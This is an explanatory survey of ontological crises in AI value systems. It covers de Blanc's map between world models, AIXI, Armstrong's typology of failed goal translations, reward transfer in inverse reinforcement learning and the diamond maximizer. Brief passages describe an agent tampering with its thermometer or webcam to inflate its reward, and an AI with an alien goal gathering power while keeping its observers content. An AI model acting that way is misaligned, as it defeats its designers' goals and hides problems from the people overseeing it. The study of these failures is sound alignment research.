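# Ontological Crises and the Translation of Values Between World Models

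## What an ontological crisis is

An ontological crisis occurs when an agent replaces its model of the world with a better one in which its goal is not well defined. The goal was about things in the old model, which the new model may describe differently, divide up or leave out. The agent can then predict the world better than before but have no clear instruction about what to do. The term comes from artificial intelligence research, but people can have the same problem. For example, someone who has built a life on religious duties and then stops believing in God has to work out which of the old aims still make sense.

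The standard example comes from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011). An agent knows classical physics, and its goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the goal is easy to write as a formula that computes the temperature from that motion and scores states higher when the result is close to the target. The agent then replaces its classical model with a quantum one. Atoms are neither basic nor sharply bounded objects in a quantum model, and the agent's version may not include them at all. The formula still needs the motion of atoms as input, which the agent can no longer supply, so the agent cannot tell good plans from bad ones until it repairs the formula.

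### The terms

A world model is what an agent uses to predict its observations and the results of its actions. The model's ontology is the kinds of things, states and properties it contains, which for the temperature agent are atoms, positions, velocities and so on. This is the computer science sense of the word, which *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) describes as the way a particular system represents reality. In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists.

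A utility function assigns each possible state or history a number for how good it is. The temperature agent's function might assign 1 to every state in which the region is within half a degree of the target and 0 to every other state. Its domain, the set of things it assigns numbers to, is the set of states of the classical model. The crisis is that the agent now has to evaluate states of a different kind, which are outside that domain.

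The agent never sees these states directly. In the simple formal models that de Blanc studies, at each time step the agent acts, the world enters a hidden state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on the current hidden state, with some element of chance. For the temperature agent, the hidden state is the whole arrangement of atoms and the sensor reading is what the thermometer shows. A latent variable is a single quantity in a world model that the agent infers rather than observes, such as the temperature in a corner with no thermometer. Most of what people care about is latent. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) gives the example of a tree. The eye receives only light, and even a perfect reasoner could not work out from a video where every atom in the tree is.

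An agent can change its beliefs without an ontological crisis. If it learns that the region is colder than it had thought, it revises its estimate of the state, and its utility function applies as before. De Blanc separates this uncertainty about the state from uncertainty about which model is correct. He adds that one might want to remove the distinction by giving the agent a single large model with utilities for only some of its states. The agent would then have to extend those utilities to the other states, which is much the same problem.

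De Blanc argues that an agent needs to be able to change its ontology because an agent with a fixed one is not very powerful. Programmers who want to write a utility function by hand need an ontology they understand, and they may not understand one that a machine has learned from experience. So he considers an agent that starts with a model its programmers understand and later moves beyond it. Pärnpuu adds that the problem grows with the agent's ability to learn and its independence. A program that analyses gene sequences might learn from new research that genes have parts its programmers had never heard of, and they could not have prepared its goal for that discovery. Where people supervise every change of model, they can rewrite the goal themselves, which Pärnpuu gave in 2016 as the reason the problem had not yet affected working systems.

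### Redefined, split or gone

How hard the goal is to repair depends on what happens to the concept it was about. Temperature can still be defined in more detailed terms. Pärnpuu counts the molecular theory of heat among the easy cases because a "bridge law" links a term of the old theory to terms of the new one. The step to quantum physics is harder because it requires a general understanding of quantum effects, not just a more detailed description of the same objects. Still, physicists have a quantum definition of temperature, based on how a system's entropy changes with its energy, and for a room full of air it agrees closely with the classical one. A person who knows both theories could therefore repair the agent's goal, but de Blanc wanted a systematic procedure that would do it without that person.

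Dictionaries list nobility of soul, personal integrity, reputation, fame, the privileges of rank and chastity as meanings of "honour". In societies where these qualities mostly went together, or where people believed they did, a goal such as defending the family's honour was clear enough. Once the qualities vary independently, the goal can be interpreted in several ways that fit the old cases about equally well but give different answers in new ones. An honest man with a ruined reputation has honour if the word means integrity, but not if it means reputation. More facts about the world may not settle which interpretation to use. Someone has to choose, or the agent needs a policy for acting while the choice is open.

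Some concepts have no counterpart in the new model. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts and wants them to actually be happy, whatever he believes about them. If there are no ghosts, neither a more detailed description nor a choice among candidate counterparts helps. Pärnpuu gives a related case, a system with the goal of finding someone's sister when that person has no sister. This seems milder because the new model still includes sisters as a kind of thing, so the goal keeps its meaning but cannot be achieved.

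People disagree about whether losing religious faith is an ontological crisis. Pärnpuu uses a devout Christian who stops believing as the introductory example of one. Wei Dai, in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), doubted that it is one, or at least a severe one, because removing the gods from an ontology of gods, oneself, other people and dumb matter changes little compared with moving to an ontology of microscopic particles. A commenter on his essay argued that goals about things that were never real pose a far harder problem than goals about real things, which always have some translation into fundamental terms, however long, if everything real reduces to physics and logic. Both points can be true, since the move to particles changes far more of the model, but a smaller change can still remove what a person valued most.

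### Goals about sensory input alone

An agent can avoid this difficulty if its utility function is defined over its own observations. A better model changes what the agent believes causes its sensor readings, but it doesn't change the set of possible sequences of readings, so a utility function over those sequences always remains defined. De Blanc's example is AIXI, an idealized agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined mathematically. No real computer could run AIXI in full, because it weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment.

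In Pärnpuu's description, AIXI receives two numbers at each tick of a clock, an observation (which can be long enough to encode a webcam picture) and a reward. Each of its hypotheses is a program that takes AIXI's actions as input and produces a predicted sequence of observations and rewards. AIXI gives more weight to the programs that predicted the latest pair correctly. It then finds the course of action with the highest expected reward up to some time horizon and takes the first step. When the results of quantum experiments arrive, programs that mimic classical physics lose weight and others gain it. This is an ordinary update for AIXI, and its goal of getting high numbers in the reward channel keeps the same meaning.

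The drawback is that the goal is now about the channel. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what happens in its environment. A reward signal is only a proxy for that, and it comes from an external system that the agent may try to manipulate. If the temperature agent's utility function is about thermometer readings, then warming the thermometer's bulb is as good as heating the room, and easier. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page from an online reference work on AI safety, makes the same point about an AIXI whose goal is to see pictures of diamonds. It could set up a device that seizes its webcam and shows it such pictures, even if no diamonds exist.

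There is also no obvious way to make AIXI pursue the diamonds themselves. Its designers know what the outputs of a hypothesis mean, because those outputs have to match the bits from the webcam. But they have no general method for finding the part of the program, if there is one, that represents a diamond. The original problem therefore remains for anyone who wants an agent to act on the world beyond its sensors. De Blanc notes that humans and other animals rely only partly on something like a reward signal.

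### How badly a translation could fail

In 2011, Stuart Armstrong asked what an AI would do if its attempt to translate its goal into a new ontology went wrong. His typology, which Pärnpuu reproduces, rates five outcomes by how dangerous they would be to people.

| Outcome | Armstrong's comment | Danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI can make no sense of the world | Very unlikely | None |
| Its utility function is a jumble, and its actions have no influence on the result | Likelihood unknown | Low |
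| Its utility function is a jumble, but its actions do have influence | People might notice the change | Very high |
| Its utility function is the old one plus a lot of noise | People would find the change hard to notice | Maximal |
| Its utility function is the old one plus a little noise | Slight chance of a tolerable result; some precautions may still work | High |

A new goal that is closer to the old one is not always safer. Armstrong thought total incomprehension improbable because the AI's own observations and deductions would have led it to the new model. The "low" rating is for a utility function that depends on something no action can steer, such as the microscopic details of a chaotic system; he expected an AI with such a function to do nothing. If its actions do make a difference, the AI has an alien goal and the usual reasons to gather power to pursue it, though the goal's strangeness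 might alert people to the problem. A noisy copy of the old goal lacks that warning sign, and because human values are complex, the distortion would probably still ruin the outcome.

Early readers thought parts of this were too hopeful. They argued that an AI that can barely affect what it values might amass resources to find out whether it can affect it after all, or might act as if it were in some improbable world where it can. A component of the system, such as one that manages memory, might also keep working coherently after the main goal no longer guided the system's behavior. And an AI with an alien goal has as much reason as any other to keep its human observers content, which weakens the case that people would notice. The arguments for and against the ratings are informal. Pärnpuu calls the typology useful but wants toy models that would show what goes wrong in each case.

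### History

- 2009: De Blanc discussed the ideas with Roko Mijic, whom he thanks in his paper.
- 2011: De Blanc published what Pärnpuu regards as the first definition of the problem, together with a translation method that de Blanc himself called ad hoc. Armstrong's typology dates from the same year.
- 2012: Wei Dai applied the problem to people, whose everyday model of the world does not match physics either, and asked whether human values have any principled translation.
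- 2015: Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, posed a concrete test: specify an agent that makes as much diamond as possible. The related Arbital page treats the search for a goal's object inside an unfamiliar model as a problem in its own right, ontology identification.
- 2020: *The Pointers Problem* moved the question from one agent's change of model to the gap between a human's model and an AI's. Work on model splintering widened it to any refinement that leaves a concept without a single natural extension.
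- 2021: In December the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published its report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of training an AI to report honestly what it believes about things that people cannot observe.
- 2025: Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved under what conditions a concept in one model is certain to have a counterpart in another.
- 2026: Friedl (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved that feedback which depends only on an agent's behaviour cannot guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect during training.

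## Carrying a utility function or a learned reward into a new model

De Blanc's repair for the temperature agent keeps the utility function and translates the new states into old ones. Suppose the agent has a utility function U defined on an old ontology, O₀, but now uses a new ontology, O₁. If it has a map φ from each state of O₁ to a state of O₀, it can score a new state by translating it and applying U to the result. The hard part is finding φ without help from a person who understands both models. De Blanc proposed a way to compute it for a simple class of models and tried it on one example.

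He imagined a program that would run before the agent was turned on and translate the programmers' utility function into every other model the agent might adopt. His paper works through the case of one old model and one new one.

### De Blanc's method

Each model has a finite number of hidden states. Each action x has a transition matrix Tˣ, whose columns stand for the current state and whose entries are the probabilities of each next state. An output matrix A has a column for each state, which lists the probability of each sensor reading in that state. Both models have the same actions and sensor readings, because de Blanc treats these as fixed facts about the agent's body.

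The map φ is stochastic, meaning it takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states. With n₀ old states and n₁ new ones, φ is a matrix with n₀ rows and n₁ columns. The translated utility of a new state is the average of the old utilities, weighted by the probabilities in that state's column.

De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on their states' labels. If the models are isomorphic, meaning identical apart from the labels, φ should match each state with its counterpart. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should come close to such a matching. He argued that the nearly isomorphic case is the relevant one, since two models of the same reality should resemble that reality and therefore each other.

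To measure how close a map comes, he added a reverse map from old states to new ones, called φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse. He then borrowed the idea of bisimulation from computer science, where two systems are bisimilar if each can simulate the other step by step. An agent could predict the effect of an action in the new model by translating its current state into the old model with φ, applying the old transition matrix, and translating the result back with φ⁻¹. Written as matrices, which apply from right to left, this is φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, and it should be close to T₁ˣ. In the other direction, φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ. The sensor readings should agree too, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.

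De Blanc measured closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q), which is the sum of P·log(P/Q) over all outcomes. It is zero when the distributions P and Q are the same. It grows as Q gives less probability to things that P makes likely, and it is infinite if Q rules out something that P allows. He treated the columns of the models' own matrices as P and the columns produced by the detours as Q, and added up the divergences. The maps to choose are the ones that minimize

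Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The paper's formula has φ⁻¹A₀φ where the second term above has A₀φ, and φA₁φ⁻¹ where the last term has A₁φ⁻¹. The printed products are a slip, because their dimensions do not fit. For example, A₀ produces sensor readings, but φ⁻¹ takes old states as input. De Blanc's explanation in the text matches the terms shown here.

In the online discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader liked the idea of minimizing differences but complained that de Blanc never explains why he uses this divergence, which is not symmetric in P and Q. The objective includes both directions of translation, which partly answers the complaint, but de Blanc doesn't argue that another measure would do worse. Another reader thought the search for specific algorithms "doomed or at least highly premature",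 because choosing and upgrading an ontology involves so many unsolved philosophical problems.

### The corridor

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can sense whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

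De Blanc searched for φ by hill climbing, which starts from random numbers and keeps making small changes that improve the score. This map was the best from ten runs.

| Old cell | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new end cells map to the old end cells, and the new middle cell is about equally likely to be either of the old middle cells. The original goal gives utility 1 to old cell 4 and 0 to the others. The translated goal gives utility 1 to new cell 5 and 0 to the others, so the goal carries over exactly. A graded goal also survives fairly well. If the old cells had utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right, the new ones get 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3, which keeps the order but makes the steps uneven.

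The fit between the models is looser than this result suggests. For example, if an agent in new cell 2 steps right, it ends up in new cell 3. In the old model, the same step goes from old cell 2 to old cell 3, which the published reverse map sends to new cell 4 with probability 0.715 and to new cell 3 with probability only 0.283. De Blanc remarked that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. That is fair for a round trip from the old model, but an agent that starts in the new middle cell has only a 0.276 chance of returning to it. (One entry in his printed round-trip matrix, 0.137, is an error. Multiplying his two maps gives 0.001.) The goal was preserved because it concerned an end of the corridor, which the sensors identify directly.

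The search also found several local optima, maps that no small change improves but that score worse than the best one. The goal of an agent that relied on hill climbing might therefore depend on its random starting numbers. De Blanc said the method is computationally intractable for large ontologies. He left open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths, and replacement sensors or motors. The last problem matters a good deal in practice because scientists often change their picture of the world after they build a new instrument.

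### Goals that a model's structure does not fix

Larger computers would help with the search, but they would not solve a second problem, which is that the method cannot always distinguish a translation that keeps the agent's goal from one that reverses it. Suppose the old model contains a sealed box that the agent can never open. The box holds a diamond in one state and glass in another, and no reading or later event depends on which. The agent values the diamond. If we take any map φ and swap its rows for these two states, with the matching swap in φ⁻¹, every prediction stays the same, and so does the score. The method therefore has no basis for choosing between the original map and the swapped one. This follows from the requirement that labels should not matter, because only the labels distinguish the two states in this model.

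Symmetry causes the same trouble even when every state affects what happens next. For example, an agent on a ring of four identical-looking cells can step clockwise or anticlockwise and wants to be in cell 1. If the new model is an exact copy of the old one, there are four perfect matchings between them, one for each rotation of the ring, and only one sends cell 1 to cell 1. An agent that remembered where it was standing could break the tie, but the objective has no term for the agent's current beliefs.

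Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error to collect reward, use bisimulation for a related purpose called state abstraction, which shrinks a large model by merging states that behave alike. Under the usual definition, states can merge only if they have equal rewards and matching transitions, so merging can't erase a distinction that the goal depends on. De Blanc's objective leaves utility out. Adding it would protect such distinctions within the old model, but it would not show which new state holds the diamond, because the new states have no utilities until the translation is complete.

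### A staircase in place of a slope

In 2013 a reader raised a different objection, about new models that are finer than the old ones. Suppose an agent's world is a line with positions 0 to 9, and its utility equals its position, so it wants to get to the far end. It then learns that there are 100 positions, 0 to 99. The obvious map from new positions to old ones divides by ten and rounds down. Positions 40 to 49 all become old position 4 and have utility 4, and utility jumps to 5 at position 50. The translated utility rises in steps of ten positions, though the agent presumably wanted it to rise steadily, and the agent has no reason to go on from position 90 to 99.

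Another reader replied that φ is stochastic, so a new position can be a mixture of two old ones, and if the mixture changes gradually, so does the average utility. The middle cell of de Blanc's corridor, with its value of 1.5, is a small example. De Blanc's objective would also rule out the rounding map if the agent could see the ends of the line, as it can in the corridor, because the map wrongly implies that position 95 looks like the far end. But it's unclear how smooth the best map would be between the ends. A single step now covers a tenth of an old position, so the old model predicts the effects of steps badly under any map. This is a form of the time-step problem that de Blanc left open.

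The reader who raised the objection thought the agent would usually not have to search for φ, because the evidence that leads scientists to a new theory tends to come with a translation. Special relativity, for instance, changed the range of possible velocities and also supplied the rule for combining them. He thought it was harder to choose a utility function once φ is known. He proposed starting with a prior over utility functions, meaning how plausible each one is before the translation. The agent then picks the most plausible function whose average over the new states that map to each old state equals that state's old utility. On the line of 100 positions, an agent whose prior favours straight lines would pick (x − 4.5)/10, which averages 4 over positions 40 to 49 and rises with every step.

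He suggested that such a prior could favour functions that are smooth, that respect the symmetries of the model or that a short program can compute. None of these criteria settles every case. If a robot is cautious about losing one resource and then discovers a previously unknown one, its old utility function doesn't determine how cautious to be about the new resource. He concluded that the designer has to supply these preferences along with the goal. This clarifies the problem but doesn't solve it, because a prior over utility functions is itself a judgment about what matters.

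### Rewards inferred from behaviour

De Blanc assumed that someone had written the right utility function for the old model. Designers often can't do that, so they use inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a reward function from the behaviour of a person or another expert. The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a model in which the agent sees the current state, takes an action and moves to a next state with some probability. These transition probabilities are called the dynamics. Each step brings a reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

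A reward function inferred from an expert's behaviour may fit that behaviour perfectly and still lead to bad actions under different dynamics. This can happen even if the states keep their meaning, so it is a simpler problem than a full ontological crisis. When an agent revises its model, the new dynamics are its improved beliefs about what its actions do.

One source of the trouble is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for going from s to s′, where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Over a long run, the agent loses on leaving each state what it gained on entering it. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, and no action can change that, so the best behaviour stays the same. Ng and his colleagues also proved that no other kind of addition is guaranteed to preserve the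 best behaviour when the dynamics are unknown. An observer who sees only optimal behaviour therefore can't tell the true reward from a shaped version of it.

The shaped reward remains harmless as long as it depends on the state the agent actually reaches. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) pointed out that this fails if the reward depends only on the current state and the action, because the learning program then has to build the next state into the reward in advance, using the old dynamics.

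For example, suppose an agent has two buttons. The red button takes it to a warm room and the blue one takes it to a cold room, wherever it starts. The true reward is 1 for each step that begins in the warm room and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.5. The best policy is always to press red. This is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 from the warm room and 1 from the cold room, where the rewards start one step later. Let Φ be these two values. The shaped reward for pressing red is then 1 + 0.5 × 2 − 2 = 0 in the warm room and 0 + 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0 in the cold room. Pressing blue gives −0.5 in both rooms. So the learned reward depends only on which button the agent presses, and no longer on whether the room is warm.

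The learned reward works until someone swaps the wires. Red now leads to the cold room, but the reward for red is still 0 and for blue still −0.5, so an agent that maximizes it will go to the cold room and stay there. If the reward had still depended on the room the agent reaches, it would have been 0 for arriving in the warm room and −0.5 for the cold one, and the agent would have switched to blue.

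As a remedy, Fu and colleagues proposed making the learned reward depend only on the current state. They proved that if the true reward also depends only on the state, and the dynamics connect the states closely enough, then a state-only reward that explains the expert's behaviour equals the true one up to a constant, and so works under any dynamics. The proof assumes that the expert chooses better actions more often according to a fixed formula, so that how much better an action is can be inferred from how often the expert chooses it. They also proved that when the true reward depends only on the state, a learned reward must do the same to work under all dynamics.

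Their algorithm, AIRL, trains one network to distinguish the expert's steps from those of a learning agent, while the agent is trained to make its steps indistinguishable from the expert's. This network has one part for the reward and another that can absorb any shaping. In small random environments with 16 states and four actions, a version whose reward depended only on the state recovered the true reward and gave optimal behaviour after the researchers changed the dynamics. A version whose reward also depended on actions did only slightly better than random behaviour after the change.

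They also tested AIRL on simulated bodies. In a maze, they moved the wall between training and testing so that the way round was on the right instead of the left, and only the state-only version reached the goal consistently. In another test, AIRL learned a reward from a four-legged "ant" that ran forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. An agent trained on the state-only reward learned to turn and crawl with its hind legs, with a mean score of 130.3 over five runs. Directly reusing a policy that copied the expert gave −58.8, while training on the true reward gave 315.5. Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance when nothing changes. On a standard running task without transfer, the state-only version scored 891.9 and the unrestricted one 1839.8.

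### What different kinds of evidence leave open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied the general version of the question in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For each kind of evidence about a reward function, they worked out which reward functions remain possible even with unlimited data. This ambiguity is harmless if all the remaining reward functions lead to the same result in the intended use. For an agent that stays in the environment where it learned, most kinds of evidence are enough to find an optimal policy.

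Moving to another environment is much harder because reward functions can also differ unnoticed in a second way. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability, and the true reward is 0 for both. A reward of +500 for X and −500 for Y has the same average, so an expert who cares about the average behaves identically under either reward function. If the probability of X rises to 0.6 in the new environment, the average under the false reward becomes 0.6 × 500 − 0.4 × 500 = 100. Other numbers would produce any other average. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever the dynamics change, one can choose any average reward for the actions and find a reward function that produces it while fitting all the old evidence. The result covers any evidence that can be computed from the expected value of each action, including the expert's behaviour.

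The proof requires rewards that can vary with the next state, so it doesn't contradict Fu and colleagues, whose rewards depend only on the current state. Whether that restriction is reasonable depends on the goal. If a person cares how an outcome came about as well as what it is, a function of the current state can express their preferences only if the state includes the relevant history.

People's comparisons between short pieces of behaviour contain more information. If the judge's error rate depends in a known way on how close the two options are, unlimited comparisons determine the reward for every transition that is possible in the old environment. A judge who never errs reveals less, because perfect comparisons show only which piece is better, not by how much. In the two-room example, even unlimited comparisons would not determine the reward for pressing red and arriving in the cold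 room, because that was impossible before the wiring changed and so no comparison included it. All of these results also assume that people err exactly as modelled, which Skalse and colleagues think is unlikely in practice.

An observer can reduce the ambiguity by watching the expert under more than one set of dynamics. Someone who saw the expert switch to the blue button after the rewiring would know that the goal was not to press red. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), recent work has shown that two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can be enough if the expert is assumed to be noisy. Since demonstrations are expensive, the paper offers algorithms that choose the dynamics for the next one, with guarantees on how many demonstrations they need.

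The main limitation of these methods for ontological crises is that they compare environments with a common set of states. If the two environments have very different reachable states, there are no guarantees, as Skalse and colleagues note, and the learned reward will mostly reflect the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies.

### People and machines that use different features

A robot and the person teaching it may describe the same scene in different terms from the start. Suppose a robot arm carries a cup over a desk, and its owner pushes the arm away from her laptop. If the robot represents the cup's height and speed but not its distance from the laptop, it has to explain the push using height and speed, and may conclude that she likes cups to be held low. *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023) describes the general risk that a person gives feedback based on her own features,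 the robot interprets it using different ones, and it learns the wrong reward. According to the paper, it is unrealistic to list in advance every feature that might matter to someone.

Some researchers have therefore tried to repair the features before learning the reward. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents a method in which a robot treats a correction it can't explain as a sign that its features are wrong. The robot then works out whether it has learned a feature badly or lacks it. It retrains a badly learned feature on artificially varied data and asks the person for new examples of a missing one. The researchers tested this on a simulated arm with seven joints, which people correct by pushing. Andreea Bobu and colleagues have developed related methods, in which people teach a robot individual features or judge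 which behaviours are similar. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) criticizes the earlier methods for relying on features chosen by hand or on simple inputs such as positions, and it uses people's preferences to adjust a robot's visual features instead.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives this problem a mathematical form close to de Blanc's. It starts from a case where people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched videos and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the learning program attributes their approval to what the hand did, it learns to hover. If it has information about what the evaluators believed, it can attribute the approval to grasping.

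In their model, a person's ontology describes each course of events as a list of numbers, each measuring how strongly one feature is present. The person gives each feature a fixed weight, and the value of the events is the sum of each strength times its weight. Her feedback follows the same formula, but with the strengths she believes are present. Given her feedback and beliefs, one can find the weights by solving linear equations.

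Their first example is a child, Alice, who rates four stories.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear telling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 together imply a weight of 2 for non-linear telling and −1 for moral lessons. The other two stories then give −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness. These four ratings are enough to predict how Alice would rate any story, as long as she cares only about these four features and the values in the table are right.

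The second example has an evaluator who rates computer code. One of four code samples has a security vulnerability, but she misses it and believes that none of the four has one. Vulnerability therefore has strength 0 in every equation, and its weight could be anything. A program could infer a reward function that favors vulnerable code and still fits all of her feedback. Lang and Forré show that adding one sample whose vulnerability she notices solves the problem, even though she still misjudges the earlier one. This solution requires the program to have correct information about what she noticed in each case.

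Knowledge of symmetries can replace data. Lang and Forré describe a grid of two by two cells in which a hand should press a button. The evaluator looks at the grid from below and can't tell the upper row from the lower one. Her feedback fits the true reward, but it fits equally well a reward that is 1 higher for pressing in one arrangement of hand and button and 1 lower for pressing in the mirror-image arrangement, because the two changes average to zero in what she sees. If the program knows that she doesn't care how the scene is oriented, and that only pressing can earn a reward, her feedback determines the reward completely.

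Nobody has a full list of a real person's features, so Lang and Forré considered using a machine's features instead. They call a matrix that converts the machine's numbers into the person's a linear ontology translation. Like de Blanc's φ, it goes from the model in use to the one in which the values make sense. Unlike φ, it does not have to be computed. If such a translation exists, and it also converts the machine's version of the person's beliefs into her actual beliefs, the program can attach weights directly to the machine's features. The result is correct when the feedback leaves no ambiguity about the reward.

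They suggest using the internal activity of a large language model as the machine's features, because other researchers have found many human concepts there in linear form. This part of the paper is a proposal without experiments. The model also has to reproduce the evaluator's mistakes, since it must represent the vulnerable code as she saw it. To achieve this, they suggest prompting the model to think like a typical evaluator, using a less capable version from earlier in its training, or beginning with tasks where the evaluator simply lacks information that the model would also lack.

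Even if a machine has a perfect copy of the evaluator's beliefs, the evaluator must sometimes notice each harmful feature that can occur, unless the machine also has prior knowledge such as a symmetry. If the machine's new model includes a kind of harm that no person has ever recognized in an example, people's feedback puts no weight on it, and the equations can't supply a weight.

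## The diamond maximizer and ontology identification

The methods for carrying over a utility function or a reward start from models that people can read. De Blanc begins with a list of hidden states for each model, and Lang and Forré begin with a list of features. A system that builds its own model may not supply such a list. Ontology identification is the problem of finding what a goal refers to in a world model whose form the designers did not know in advance. The standard test case is a machine that makes diamonds.

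### A program that makes diamonds

The task is to write a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond if it had unlimited computing power. The program doesn't have to be practical. As with AIXI, it is enough to state exactly what it would compute.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms that share electrons, in covalent bonds, with exactly four other carbon atoms. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, however many neutrons it has. The utility of a history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded in this way, measured along each atom's own path through space and time.

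Yudkowsky chose diamond because it is much simpler than what people care about. If an agent built to make people happy does something terrible, the reason may be that its designers described happiness badly. Diamond has a short physical definition, so a failure to specify a diamond maximizer would show that complicated human values are not the only difficulty. The definition is slightly too broad, since it also covers lonsdaleite, a rarer crystal in which each carbon atom is bonded to four others. But he accepts any precise definition whose maximum is something people would recognize as diamond, and lonsdaleite seems close enough.

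A diamond maximizer on a physical computer would also have to protect its hardware, build machines that share its goal and deal with other agents that can predict its behavior. Yudkowsky's "unreflective" version removes these problems by running the program on a computer that is separate from the world and exchanges only inputs and outputs with it. He thinks ontology identification is then plausibly the main difficulty left. One early commenter doubted that making diamonds is a much easier goal than the ones people really want an AI to have.

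Arbital divides what remains into two difficulties, an unknown substrate and an unknown representation. The substrate is what diamonds ultimately consist of. The definition mentions protons, which consist of quarks, and quarks might consist of something undiscovered. The representation is the way the AI's model encodes diamonds, which designers might not know even if their physics is complete. Suppose they show the system diamond, graphite and soot and note which parts of its memory become active. If the system then reorganizes its memory to save computing time, they have to start again, although nobody has learned any new physics. Arbital expects designers to run into this second difficulty long before any AI discovers a new layer of matter.

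### Why nobody can count the diamonds inside AIXI

AIXI's hypotheses are programs, so to make it pursue diamonds, its designers would need a function that reads the working memory of any program that predicts accurately and returns the number of diamonds. Two programs can make the same predictions with completely different memories, so the designers can't tell from a program's predictions alone how its memory represents diamonds.

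One program might model AIXI's surroundings atom by atom in an unknown format. Arbital also describes a program that simulates a large universe in which a superintelligent civilization evolves and has a reason to predict AIXI's webcam. A diamond counter would have to find the civilization in the program's memory, work out how it thinks and look for a concept that resembles diamond. Even then, the method would work only if the civilization had already calculated how much diamond there is around AIXI. Limiting the programs' length and running time makes AIXI finite but doesn't solve the problem of interpreting the programs that remain.

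### AIXI-atomic

Designers could respond by allowing the agent only hypotheses they can read. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary agent, AIXI-atomic, whose designers know the physics of about 1900 and nothing about nuclei. Each of its hypotheses is a simulated universe of classical atoms, written in the same format. A carbon atom is an entry with the code 6, followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the 6s whose list contains exactly four other 6s.

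The example needs two generous assumptions. First, the simulations include whatever extra rules are necessary to reproduce everything the designers have observed, because classical physics gets even familiar things wrong (it implies that a hot oven gives off unlimited energy at short wavelengths). Second, each simulated universe contains one hypercomputer, which is the agent itself, and the agent knows how to turn the simulated light reaching its webcam into predicted webcam data.

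The agent then updates and plans as AIXI does, except that it runs each simulated universe forward and counts the diamond instead of adding up predicted rewards.

This agent would make diamonds in a universe of classical atoms. In our universe, it eventually sees the results of nuclear and quantum experiments, which no straightforward arrangement of classical atoms produces. The agent can only consider universes made of classical atoms, so the simplest hypothesis that still fits is an enormous computer made of those atoms, which simulates a quantum universe and feeds the results to the agent's webcam.

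Under this hypothesis, a real diamond in front of the webcam is only data in the giant computer's memory. It adds no 6s to the count, so the agent gives it no value. The agent instead tries to increase the amount of diamond in the outer universe, where it believes the giant computer is. Arbital doesn't claim to know what this would look like, but the agent might look for ways to influence the giant computer and use the matter around it only for that purpose.

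By the usual definition, AIXI-atomic never has an ontological crisis, because its ontology can't change and so its utility function is always well defined. But its goal is about a universe that does not exist. AIXI also avoids the crisis, but its goal is about its sensors.

### Zero probability and constant utility

Letting AIXI-atomic also consider universes made of quarks is not enough if its utility function still looks for entries with the code 6. Those universes contain no such entries, so the function returns the same number for all of them. Arbital points out that the agent then behaves exactly like one that thinks quark universes are impossible.

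To see why, let q be the probability of quark universes, k the constant utility they receive, and E the diamond that a plan is expected to produce if the universe consists of classical atoms. The plan's expected utility is

(1 − q)E + qk.

A plan can affect what the agent observes but not which kind of universe it is in, so q and k are the same for every plan. If q is less than 1, the best plan is therefore the one with the highest E. An agent that gives quark universes zero probability also maximizes E.

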